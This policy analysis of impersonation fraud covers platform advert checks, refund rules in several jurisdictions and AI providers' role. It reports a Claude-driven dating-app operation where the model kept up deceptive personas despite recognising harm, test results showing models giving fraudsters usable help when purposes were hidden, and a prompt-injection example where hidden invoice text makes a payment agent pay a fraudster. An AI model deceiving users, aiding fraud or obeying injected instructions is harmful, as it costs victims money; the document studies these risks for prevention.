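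In Taiwan, scam groups also seem to be shifting from adverts to private messages in which they pose as acquaintances, according to warnings reported in Yang (2025), *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* (the headline should read 7.8 million). Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs expects platforms to provide real-time alerts on private messages, friend requests and suspicious links, among other measures (*Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*). As with a bank's warning, a criminal can tell the victim to expect such an alert.

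### Fewer adverts do not always mean smaller losses

The published results mostly count adverts, removals or complaints, which do not measure how much money victims lost. Meta said it removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025, up to early November, and user reports of scam adverts fell by 58% over 18 months. A high number of removals could mean better policing or more attempts to run scam adverts. The fall in reports is more encouraging, but people may stop reporting adverts if they think the platform will ignore them.

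In Britain, by contrast, APP losses that began online rose from roughly £140 million in 2024 to £184 million in 2025, based on UK Finance's percentage breakdown. This does not disprove Meta's figures, because those are worldwide and the British losses involve every online platform. Investment scams also take time to come to light, so some of the 2025 losses came from adverts that ran earlier.

Even a count of scam adverts can mislead. In Japan, Meta's staff identified the words and celebrity names people searched for in its public library of adverts. They ran the same searches repeatedly, deleting the scams they found, until the searches had turned up none for four days. Stone argues that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform, but anyone who judged the whole platform by those searches would have greatly underestimated the number of scams on it. Reuters reports that Meta adopted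 the method in other markets, including Europe and the United States.

A better test would use a random sample of the adverts people see and bank records of the platform each victim named. Dating each loss by when the victim paid, as Frontier Economics did for the UK refund rule, would correct for much of the delay in reporting. If losses that began with adverts fell after verification while losses that began with phone calls did not, verification would be the likely cause.

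Reuters reports that a British regulator linked Meta's products to 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. UK Finance, using bank records, attributes only 30% of that year's losses to all online sources, but 76% of cases. The widely quoted 54% is therefore more likely to be a share of cases, many of them small purchase scams.

### The platforms' case and the banks' case

Platforms reasonably object to stricter checks because mistakes hurt honest advertisers. A small shop that depends on Instagram could lose most of its sales if Meta wrongly closes its account. Some scams are also hard to tell from ordinary marketing. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest included offers of 80% off a designer brand, which could have come from a real shop. But they also included job adverts from people falsely claiming to represent large technology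 companies, which a check on the advertiser's employer should catch.

Some websites also have little control over the adverts they show. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 1* (2026) explains that a site may sell its advertising space through a chain of intermediaries, one of which picks the winning bid, so the site may never learn who the advertiser is. Lack of control is a weaker defence for a company that runs its own advertising system and deals with the advertiser or its agency.

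UK Finance, which represents the banks, argues that only banks have to refund victims, while other industries profit from fraud on their services. Banks would benefit if other firms did more or paid more, but Meta's documents support the claim about profit. UK Finance wants the government to make online marketplaces verify sellers and offer secure payments. It also reports that a major platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts when UK Finance shared intelligence with it, so better cooperation could help without a new law.

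The consumer group Which? also wants the UK's rules on fraudulent adverts in force as soon as possible, though it has no refund costs to reduce.

### The UK's unfinished rules

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, but its duties on paid scam adverts are still not in force and cannot begin until Parliament approves a code of practice. Platforms already have to deal with fraudulent posts and profiles, because the Act treats certain fraud offences as a priority, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026). Ofcom published a draft of the code in July 2026, took comments until 2 October and plans to issue the final version by mid-2027.

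Ofcom estimates that fraudulent adverts could cost UK users and the wider economy more than £800 million a year. If the code reduced people's exposure to these adverts by 10% to 30%, it would save £600 million to £2 billion over ten years, while each service would pay £15 million to £45 million. Even the lowest saving would cover the costs of 13 services at the top of that range.

The 10% to 30% range is an illustration, not a measurement. Taiwan's experience makes it plausible for adverts, since Meta's tests found a fall of up to 29%. But Ofcom's estimate covers only the UK, so an advert that moved from British users to Irish ones would count as a gain.

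The cost of verification also depends on how thorough it is. Ofcom puts the cost of setting up account checks at £109,000 to £313,000 per service, but accepts that this is probably too low because it leaves out some of the work. It assumes that each check is a code sent by email or text at 4p or 5p a time, which comes to no more than £20,000 for 400,000 new advertisers a year. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 each, or at least $8 million for the same number. A code shows that someone controls an email address or phone number, so it stops a criminal from posing as Helen's bank only if the platform makes sure that the address or number belongs to the bank.

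The draft code covers only paid adverts. According to Ofcom, adverts are the second most common way fraudsters reach people online, after messages sent directly to them. The code would not cover the text and phone call that began the fraud against Helen.

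## What can AI providers do to stop impersonation fraud?

If software wrote Helen's text message or spoke on the call, its provider had a chance to act before the phone network did. An AI provider can refuse requests, verify its customers, require proof that a speaker agreed to have their voice cloned, mark its output as AI-made, ban accounts and share what it learns. Tests suggest that safeguards make text models less useful to fraudsters. But no study so far has linked any AI provider's safeguard to lower fraud losses, and fraudsters can often find another tool.

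### What each provider can see

| Tool | What its provider sees | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | Every request and reply, often over weeks | Refuse, ban the account, share leads |
| Voice cloning | The sample recording, the script and the customer's details | Require the speaker's consent, verify the customer |
| Image or video generator | The request, any uploaded face and the result | Refuse forged documents and real people's faces, mark the result |
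| Website builder | The finished site and its address | Take the site down |

Text-model providers see the most of a gang's activity, because the gang may use the model all day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens requests and replies with classifiers, programs that look for harmful content. It also summarises large numbers of conversations to find patterns, since a single request can look innocent. In 2025 it banned the operators of a recruitment scam who posed as hiring managers from real organisations. Many honest people ask Claude to rewrite clumsy English as a native speaker would, and the scammers had made the same request, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

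Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger case. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although Claude was behind about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 users exchanged messages with more than 4,700 of these fake profiles, and had to buy credits to keep chatting. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including a few in which it had identified the harm in its reasoning. Anthropic could recognise the fraud only by looking across the whole operation, because the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app and no single conversation revealed the deception.

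A voice-cloning company can ask for proof of consent. For example, it could have the speaker read a new sentence aloud and compare that voice with the sample to be cloned. A criminal who copied someone's voice from a social media clip would struggle to get that person to read the sentence.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, tested six products in 2025 for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four lacked basic protection against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked testers only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the legal right to clone the voice (IT Brew, 2025). Publicly available recordings were enough to make the clones (Axios, *AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025). Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and an email address (Claburn, The Register).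 A stranger could therefore clone a voice at three of the six companies with a name, an email address and an unsupported declaration. Descript also required a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports thought users could easily get round it.

Some of these companies may have tightened their checks since the test, but complaints have continued. In 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, filed one about Speechify.

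Even a perfect consent check would stop only callers who imitate a particular person. Helen has never heard her bank's fraud team, so her caller could use a ready-made synthetic voice or his own. If he used a synthetic one, the voice company would have to judge the script to stop him, which is hard because real banks also ring customers about suspicious payments. A strict check would also shut out some honest users, such as people who have lost their voice to illness and want to rebuild it from old recordings. They would need another way to prove who they are.

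AI providers can recognise requests for forged documents more easily than requests for scam scripts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network whose members made images of fake passports and legal notices. Few honest customers need a realistic passport image, so a provider can refuse such requests with little effect on other users. Live video is harder to police because gangs can run face-swapping software on their own computers. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably in China, that had asked ChatGPT for guidance on such software (OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026)). The company could not see any calls that followed.

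A company that builds and hosts websites can search its customers' sites for a bank's name or logo and remove the fakes. A text model's provider can no longer see a site once the customer copies the code elsewhere. Anthropic faced this problem when it banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system ran on the intelligence service's own machines, so the ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance.

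### How much help do models give fraudsters?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this on text models. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. They wrote sequences of 12 requests covering each stage of a crime, from planning and choosing targets to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. Only some of the sequences stated the criminal purpose.

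The researchers sent these requests to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI. Another model graded 20,088 exchanges, scoring each reply from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first measured whether the reply gave the criminal something usable, and the second whether it gave information that would be hard to find with a search engine. A 1 meant a refusal, and a 4 on the first scale meant material ready for immediate use.

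| Replies scoring 4 or more | All 14 models | Two models with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Usable material | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| Hard-to-find information | 7.5% | 10.7% |

Most replies were of little use to a criminal: on the first scale, 88.5% were refusals or contained only generic information. The right-hand column shows two open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrained to remove their safeguards. They produced usable material four times as often as the group as a whole, which suggests that safeguards matter. They often included ethical warnings but gave the help anyway.

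Commercial models also differed widely. When requests did not state a criminal purpose, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a predicted average information score of 1.77, while Mistral Medium's was 3.11, higher than either of the models without safeguards. A fraudster might therefore get more help by switching providers, without running a model himself.

Hiding a request's purpose raised the average score for usable material by 0.86 points. The effect was largest for identity theft, where requests were more technical and models almost always refused if the purpose was plain. It was smaller for executive impersonation and romance scams, where harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones.

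These results probably understate the help that gangs get. The test requests were about planning and running a crime, whereas members of one network that OpenAI banned mostly wanted translations. The test covered only text, used no advanced techniques for defeating safeguards, and relied on experts' judgement of what a search engine would find. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer or larger models did not consistently give more help, so today's models would not necessarily give more just because they are more capable.

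Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen came closer to measuring harm. Mai and colleagues report that the pair tested six models over 240 interactions and sent AI-written phishing emails to older volunteers, 11% of whom fell for them. So the emails can work, but the figure alone does not show whether emails written by a person would have fooled fewer people, or how many volunteers would have gone on to send money.

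### What happened to the banned gangs

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes two scam networks that very likely operated from Cambodia. One posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. It bought adverts on social media, used a chatbot built on OpenAI's models as a flirtatious receptionist, then passed targets to workers who pressed them to make larger and larger payments. The other posed as law firms and as the FBI's complaints centre, and charged fraud victims for help recovering their money. In July OpenAI reported on a third network, the one that had forged passports. Some of its members posed as police officers and demanded payment of invented fines.

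OpenAI banned the accounts in all three cases. It could not verify how much victims had lost, because its main evidence was what the scammers typed. Their messages suggested that the dating network was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI's reports on the three cases mention no arrests, and neither does Anthropic's report on the dating apps. All four operations lost access to a tool but, as far as the reports show, kept their staff, scripts and the accounts that received the money.

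A scam that relies on AI for most of its conversations would be hard to run without it, but most gangs seem to rely on it less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) supports the National Assessment Centre's view that criminals mainly use AI to improve existing operations. According to the February report, the dating scam's reach came largely from its targeted adverts. Removing those adverts might have protected victims more than cutting off the scammers' access to the model.

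### How easily fraudsters can switch

A banned user can open another account, switch to another provider, or run an open-weight model on his own computer. No provider sees requests to a model he runs himself, so none can refuse them or ban him. One of the two models without safeguards in the British test was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a good home computer.

There is little direct evidence on how often banned fraudsters switch, but other users have done so. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it, according to OpenAI. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. Staff at another Chinese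 AI company, Zhipu, switched from Anthropic's best-protected public model to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. These organisations have far more money and expertise than most fraud gangs, but the dating-app studio also obtained access through resellers who rotated accounts.

The effect of a block depends on how many fraudsters switch:

**share of fraud prevented = share that uses the blocked tools × share of those fraudsters who find no substitute**

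As a made-up example, suppose half of all frauds use tools that providers can block. If 80% of those fraudsters find another tool or carry on without AI, blocking prevents 10% of fraud (50% × 20%).

| Share of frauds using the blocked tools | Share of those fraudsters who find a substitute | Fraud prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 18% |

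The figures in the table are for substitutes that work as well as the original tool. If the 40% of fraudsters who switch take 10% less money because their messages are clumsier or slower, the block prevents another 4% of fraud, for a total of 14%.

In the earlier example of a gang that tries to take £2 million, even a 10% reduction in fraud would save as much as raising the share that banks stop from 40% to 46%. It would also protect people who pay by routes outside the UK refund rules. But if half of all frauds already rely on commercial AI tools, most of those fraudsters must be using them undetected, and a provider has to find them before it can block them.

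### What providers gain by banning large operations

AI companies can reasonably reply that a ban also interrupts scams already under way. A gang that has connected a model to thousands of conversations has to rebuild that connection, and its targets may grow suspicious in the meantime.

A ban has little effect on a gang's income unless bans recur. If a gang takes $5,000 a day and a ban stops it for three days, it loses $15,000, which is under 1% of its takings for the year. If it is banned every month, it loses about 10%. Providers would have to detect new accounts quickly to ban a gang that often. Sharing information would help, since the dating-app studio used different companies' models for conversation, suggested replies and images. Anthropic passed details to the other AI companies, and to Apple and Google, whose stores distributed the apps.

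Resellers may be a better target than individual fraudsters, because closing one reseller network could cut off many customers. Anthropic found that the same networks often serve many organisations, and that most of the dating-app studio's accounts belonged to such networks. Resellers supply disposable accounts much as mule recruiters supply bank accounts, but nobody has shown that resellers are any harder to replace than mules.

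The information in a gang's conversations may be more valuable than the disruption. Workers in the Indonesian dating scam asked ChatGPT for status reports that identified each victim and estimated how much more the gang could take. Members of the fake law-firm network used it to draft payment instructions. A scammer who pastes such an instruction into a translator may reveal the destination account before the victim has paid. If the provider recognised the scam at that point, a bank or exchange could block the account in time.

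This would require a provider to act within minutes and have a lawful way to share the details. OpenAI says it gave information to industry partners and relevant authorities, but it does not say in its case studies whether any bank received an account number or whether anyone warned the people in the status reports. Information does flow in the other direction, since OpenAI's investigation of the third network began with a lead from WhatsApp.

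To gather leads, a provider has to scan honest users' conversations too, which reduces their privacy. A provider that bans a gang at once also learns little about it, but more victims lose money if the provider watches the gang for a month first. If a gang switches to running its own open-weight model, the provider gets no leads.

Providers can also help the people scammers target. OpenAI says ChatGPT flags more scams than it helps carry out, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. One gang's account can reach hundreds of people, so comparing how often each happens would not show which has the greater effect. If her caller had given her the chance, Helen could have asked a chatbot whether banks ever tell customers to move money to a safe account.

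### Marking AI output

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (European Commission, 2026). Breaking the rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Under the Commission's voluntary code of practice (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*), providers should generally use several layers of marking, and people who use AI to make deepfakes should label them (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

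*Safer and more transparent AI*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists fraud and impersonation among the risks the rules are meant to address. It is too early to measure the rules' effect on either, because the deadline for older systems passed only days ago.

A mark of this kind would not have helped Helen. The EU rules do not protect people in Britain, but a customer in France would have much the same problem. The mark is meant to be read by software, and an ordinary phone does not check a caller's voice for one. Phone networks also compress sound, which may damage the mark. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) makes the general objection that most people who receive marked content cannot read the marks, although detectors can.

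One common way to mark AI-generated text is to make the model slightly favour certain words, but software needs a long passage to detect the pattern. A two-line text message about a card payment is probably too short.

Article 50 also requires AI systems that talk to people to disclose that they are AI. The Commission's guidelines suggest a spoken statement at the start of a voice conversation, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Honest companies will presumably comply, but criminals who control their own voice agents will leave the statement out. If people get used to hearing it, they may be more likely to believe that a caller who doesn't make it is human.

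Marks should be more useful where a firm receives the file and can run a detector on it. A bank could check the selfie or identity document that a new customer uploads, or the voice of someone using telephone banking. A platform could check an advert that shows a celebrity recommending an investment. Marking may therefore do more to keep out fake customers and fake adverts than to expose fake calls to victims. Criminals can still use tools that add no marks, so a file without one may still be fake.

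### Measuring the effect on losses

Mai and colleagues note that reports of AI-enabled crime rarely name the model involved or describe how its defences performed. Without that information, nobody can compare losses before and after a provider tightened its safeguards, or losses from frauds that used well-protected models with losses from frauds that used poorly protected ones. Bans and refusals are easier to count, but the totals are as ambiguous as platforms' counts of removed adverts.

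Investigators could use crypto payments to test whether banning a gang from an AI service reduces its fraud. The provider may have wallet addresses from the gang's payment instructions, and anyone can see payments to those addresses. Investigators could compare payments before and after the ban with payments to similar scams whose operators kept their accounts. If payments dipped for three days and then recovered, the gang had probably found a substitute for the service. If they stopped, investigators would have to check whether the gang had changed wallets.

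## How should losses be divided among banks, platforms and AI providers?

Under the UK's rule, two payment firms share the cost of Helen's refund. The phone network that carried the call and any company that supplied the caller's script or voice pay nothing. The best way to divide a loss depends partly on fairness but mostly on what each firm would do differently if it had to pay.

A common principle in law and economics is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who developed the idea for accidents in 1970, called this party the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose a platform could keep out a fake advert for £1, while a bank would have to spend £20 on staff time to catch the resulting payment. If the platform bears the loss, it will spend the £1 to avoid it, and the bank saves £20. The principle is harder to apply to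 impersonation fraud because several firms can each stop some of it, but none can stop it all.

### What a half share pays for

A firm that bears half of each loss saves 50p for every £1 of fraud it prevents. It will therefore buy a control that costs 40p for each £1 prevented, but not one that costs 60p, even though the second would save 40p overall. A firm that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to buy any control.

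UK firms refund only about 65% of scam losses, so preventing £1 of fraud saves each of the two firms an average of about 33p (50% × 65%), not 50p. They seem to have spent more than that. Frontier Economics estimates firms' extra spending on prevention at £31 million to £41 million a year, or 42p to 56p for each £1 by which fraud fell. If fraud would otherwise have grown, the cost per £1 prevented was lower, because firms prevented more than the fall shows. Firms also told Frontier that they wanted to protect customers and keep their trust, so avoiding refunds is not their only motive.

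The problem grows when more firms are involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals would take £100 from victims and that three firms could each stop a different part of it:

- The platform could stop £40 by checking advertisers, at a cost of £4.
- The receiving firm could stop £30 by looking for mule accounts, at a cost of £12.
- The sending firm could stop £20 by telephoning more customers, at a cost of £12.

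All three controls are worth buying, since spending £28 on them would prevent £90 of fraud. The table shows which ones firms would buy if they considered only their own losses.

| Who bears the loss | Controls that firms buy | Fraud that remains | Fraud plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | None | £100 | £100 |
| The sending firm | Phone calls | £80 | £92 |
| Both payment firms, half each | Mule checks | £70 | £82 |
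| All three firms, a third each | Advertiser checks | £60 | £64 |
| Any firm without its control pays for the fraud that control would have stopped | All three | £10 | £38 |

Giving the platform an equal share of the loss helps a lot, because its control is so cheap. But the receiving firm then drops its mule checks, which cost 40p and now save it only 33p. Each further firm that shares the loss weakens the others' incentives in the same way.

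The last rule works best in the example because each firm faces the whole cost of its own failure. To apply it, a regulator has to know which controls are worth having and update its list as criminals adapt. A firm that has every control on the list gains nothing by doing more. If no firm is at fault, the victim bears the £10 of fraud that gets past all three.

Greater liability for banks would also mean more delays for honest customers. If Helen's bank had to pay all of her £8,000 and a wrongly delayed payment cost it £12, it would gain by holding any payment with more than a 0.15% chance of being fraudulent, half the threshold under the present split. Most of the payments it held would be genuine.

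### How five systems divide the loss

| | Who pays the victim | For which payments | What decides the claim | Loss data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Sending and receiving firms, half each | Most domestic transfers that a victim makes under deception | Whether the firm can prove gross negligence | Losses and refunds, partly by firm |
| EU (not yet in force) | Usually the victim's own payment firm | Transfers after someone poses as that firm, and others it should have stopped | Whether the firm can prove gross negligence, or that it did its checks | Yearly report planned, including refusals |
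| Singapore | The bank, or failing that the phone network | Transfers that a thief makes after phishing | Whether either firm broke a listed duty | Police figures for all scams |
| Australia | Any regulated firm at fault | Any scam | Whether a firm broke its duty and so caused the loss | Losses that victims report |
| US | The victim's bank | Transfers the victim did not authorise | Who authorised the transfer | Victims' complaints |

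Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, resembles the last rule in the invented example. If Helen had typed her password into a fake bank website and a thief had emptied her account, the bank would pay if it had failed in a listed duty, such as alerting her as the money left. If the bank had met its duties, the phone network would pay if it had failed in one of its own, such as blocking texts from unregistered senders. If both had complied, Helen would bear the loss. This makes claims simpler to settle because nobody has to weigh one firm's blame against the other's.

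But the framework does not cover payments that the victim authorised, so Helen would get nothing for the transfer she actually made. Most losses to callers posing as government officials are probably excluded too, because the victims usually make the transfers themselves. The framework also leaves out online platforms.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in 2025, covers a much wider range of scams and firms. It lets the government impose duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, so Helen would need to show that a firm had failed in its duty and that this had caused her loss. Most of the evidence would be in the firms' records. An ombudsman can ask for those records, but a dispute with a bank, a phone company and a platform at once is likely to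 be slow. It is too early to tell whether the Australian duties reduce losses.

In the United States, who bears the loss depends mostly on whether the customer authorized the payment. Thoelcke (2026) explains in *Banks Say You Authorized It* that a customer who reports a stolen card within two business days generally loses no more than $50. A customer who moves $10,000 to a "safe account" on the instructions of a fake fraud department can lose all of it. Thoelcke cites a government report in which banks justified refusing refunds by pointing out that the customer had supplied account numbers, PINs or codes from text messages.

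The same report shows that monthly complaints about domestic money transfers were about 14 times as high in 2025 as in the previous two years. The rise is so steep that changes in how people complain probably explain part of it. American regulators lack records like the UK's of when each victim paid, so they could not measure a new refund rule's effect nearly as well.

### The EU's narrower refund and wider duty

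The EU's Payment Services Regulation is close to becoming law. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but Parliament still has to hold a second reading. The rules will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*). If the regulation is published in early 2027, the first rules would take effect in the second half of 2028.

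The agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives consumers a full refund, with no cap, when a criminal impersonates their bank through a channel that appears to be the bank's. If Helen lived in France, she would qualify, because her screen showed the bank's number. She would have to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police, and the bank would then have 15 business days to pay or explain a refusal. If the bank refused because of gross negligence, it would have to prove that she had been grossly negligent.

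Helen would not have this right to a refund if the caller had posed as a police officer or a tax official, and her claim would be doubtful if he had rung from an ordinary mobile and said he was working from home. In the UK, fake police officers and fake bank staff together accounted for just under 10% of APP losses in 2025, so a refund right limited to bank impersonation would cover less than a tenth of those losses.

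The regulation also contains a wider duty, which could matter more. A bank that has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud must suspend the payment, and if it does not, the customer does not bear the loss. The receiving firm must return the money if the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible". Both firms must monitor payments, and the sending firm must refund the customer if it cannot show that both did. The firms bear the burden of proof. A victim of a fake police officer could therefore still recover her money if the bank's software flagged the payment but the bank let it through.

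That gives banks an incentive to keep their detection software crude, because better software produces more evidence that they had reason to suspect fraud. The duty to monitor limits this incentive, but supervisors will need to judge how good a bank's monitoring is, as well as whether it took place. As in the UK, an unusual payment is not enough on its own to justify suspicion.

The regulation will produce better data than most countries have. Payment firms must report at least once a year how many fraudulent payments they refunded, how many refunds they refused and why, and the EU's banking authority and the ECB will publish the totals. But the European Commission does not have to report on whether the right to a refund covers the appropriate cases until seven years after the regulation enters into force, which probably means 2034.

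### Should platforms repay the banks?

UK banks argue that technology companies should bear some of the losses because so many frauds start on their services. Many of the people Frontier interviewed also objected that the refund rule gives only one part of the chain an incentive to prevent fraud.

The best argument against making platforms repay banks is that it would weaken the banks' reason to stop fraud. If Helen's bank could recover half of its £4,000 loss from a platform, stopping her payment would save it £2,000 instead of £4,000, even though it would still be the last firm able to act before the money left her account. Governments could avoid this by fining platforms instead, because a fine paid to the state would give platforms a reason to act without reducing the bank's potential loss. Banks would like that less because they would get no money back.

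The EU has chosen to make hosting services, which store content for their users and include social media platforms, compensate payment firms in limited cases. A hosting service must do so if it knew about illegal content, failed to remove it quickly, and that content led to a loss the payment firm had to refund. René Repasi, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, called the provision a win for the Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament/EU Council agreement is “win for Parliament”, says René Repasi*.

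For example, a criminal sets up a social media page in the name of a French bank. The bank reports the page to the platform, as the regulation requires of payment firms when fraudulent online content leads to payment fraud. If the platform leaves the page up and another customer loses €5,000 through it, the bank refunds the customer and claims the €5,000 from the platform. Because of the bank's report, the platform cannot say that it did not know about the page.

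The clause covers little fraud, because it applies only to refunds for unauthorised payments and for impersonation of the customer's own bank. Someone who invests after seeing a faked video of a politician recommending an investment has no automatic right to a refund, so the bank usually has nothing to claim. If the bank has to refund that customer because it ignored warning signs, it cannot pass the cost on under this clause. Fraudsters posing as bank staff often contact customers by phone. The new rules require phone networks to take measures against faked numbers, but the clause does not make them compensate banks.

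Platforms reply that they handle huge amounts of content, cannot see the payments that follow, and would remove honest adverts if they had to pay for every mistake. This is a reasonable argument against strict liability (liability without fault), but it is much weaker for a company that has ignored a report, as Meta often did. Making platforms liable only for fraud they know about can also reward them for not looking, which is why banks' duty to report content is an important part of the EU's approach.

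Consumer groups such as Which? have argued for refunds that do not depend on the victim finding out which firm was at fault. A victim may not be able to tell whether her phone network should have blocked the call or her bank should have noticed the new account. If one firm has to refund her first, the firms can argue about their shares afterwards, with their own lawyers and records.

The main objection is that firms may pass these costs on through higher charges, including to customers who were never defrauded, and may close or refuse accounts that look risky. Some people told Frontier that they feared these closures and refusals. Frontier found no clear evidence of serious harm to the market so far, but its data cover only the first year, and smaller and growing firms may find the costs harder to bear.

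### Charging the companies that supply the deception

AI providers pay none of these losses unless a court finds them at fault. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed banning any company, including an AI provider, from supplying goods or services that it knows, or has reason to know, someone is using for unlawful impersonation. The FTC would bring the cases, so victims would not have to sue.

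Much depends on what counts as a "reason to know". Every large AI provider knows that some of its users are criminals. If that general knowledge were enough, a provider could protect itself only by refusing much ordinary work. But a provider that receives a detailed complaint about a customer and keeps the account open clearly has a reason to know.

The difficult cases lie in between. A voice-cloning company that accepts a ticked box as proof of consent does not know which clones are fraudulent, but it could easily foresee that some will be, and a better check is available. The provider of a text model that helps someone improve the English in a job offer has far less warning of fraud. The standard therefore suits specialised voice tools better than general text models.

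Proving which model a criminal used is a bigger obstacle to making providers share individual losses. Victims can seldom tell whether a criminal used AI at all, still less whose model it was. What a provider expects to pay for each £1 of fraud that uses its model is:

**expected payment = provider's share of the loss × chance that someone can prove its model was used**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law makes providers pay 30% of a loss and that investigators can identify the model in 2% of cases. The provider expects to pay 0.6p for each £1 of fraud (30% × 2%), so it has almost no reason to spend on prevention. To restore the full 30p, courts would have to charge it £15 for every £1 lost in the cases where investigators identified its model. Few courts would do that, and what a provider paid would depend heavily on luck.

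Better records would raise the 2%. Providers could keep logs longer, and the marks that EU law now requires on AI output might identify the tool that made a recording. But a provider that investigates fraud on its service and publishes its findings would produce evidence against itself. Liability that rises with a provider's knowledge could discourage reports like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the best sources on how gangs use AI.

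A provider's share of losses should also reflect how much difference it made. If 80% of fraudsters would have switched to another tool when blocked, a provider's failure to block them accounts for about a fifth of the losses. Charging it for the full amount would lead it to spend too much on prevention and turn away too many honest users.

Loss-sharing is hardest to apply to open-weight models, because the developer never sees the criminal's requests and may be in another country. If only companies that run models for customers had to pay, criminals would have one more reason to run open-weight models themselves. Making developers pay for every later misuse would discourage them from releasing models that researchers and small companies use legitimately.

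Specific duties backed by fines suit AI providers better than a share of each loss. A regulator can check whether a voice-cloning company verifies consent, identifies its customers and acts on complaints without knowing whose software was used to call Helen. For open-weight models, such duties could cover little beyond testing before release.

### When the criminal deceives an AI agent

Proof is much less of a problem when an AI system makes the payment itself. An AI agent can search for a product, choose a seller and pay, or settle a company's bills. The volume of these payments is still small but growing. RUSI reports that AI agents account for 2.5% of searches at the British retailer John Lewis, up from 0.3% a year earlier, though searches are not purchases.

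RUSI's analysis, published on 2 December 2026, uses the example of a very small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details. This technique is called prompt injection because the criminal hides instructions in material the software was only supposed to read. The agent pays the fraudster without the owner clicking on anything, speaking to anyone or approving this payment.

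UK law offers the owner two routes to a refund, and RUSI finds that neither fits this case well. The first covers unauthorised payments, which the bank must refund promptly. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented, but the payer can consent in advance, and the owner did give the agent permission to pay bills. The second is the refund rule for APP fraud, which applies when a fraudster deceives "a consumer", a term that includes very small businesses. The rules do not specify what happens when the fraudster deceives the consumer's software.

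A good deal turns on the permission the owner gave.

| What the owner told the agent | Did the owner authorise the payment? | Possible refund |
|---|---|---|
| Pay my existing suppliers at the bank details on file | Probably not, because the account was new | As an unauthorised payment |
| Pay any invoice below £1,000 | Probably | Only if deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the owner |

There is a reasonable case for treating an AI agent's mistake as its owner's. If a clerk had paid the false invoice, few people would deny that the fraudster had deceived the business. The counterargument is that refund rules are based on human weaknesses such as fear and trust, and that a bank's warning or phone call may not reach a human. A warning does not help when the agent has been deceived unless the bank can reach its owner.

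The owner has a stronger argument under the EU's text. Under it, a payment is not authorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the customer's consent, and the owner could say that the fraudster modified the payment by changing the account number. The bank could answer that nobody changed the payment order after the agent sent it. The bank would have to prove authorisation, and a correct login would not necessarily be enough.

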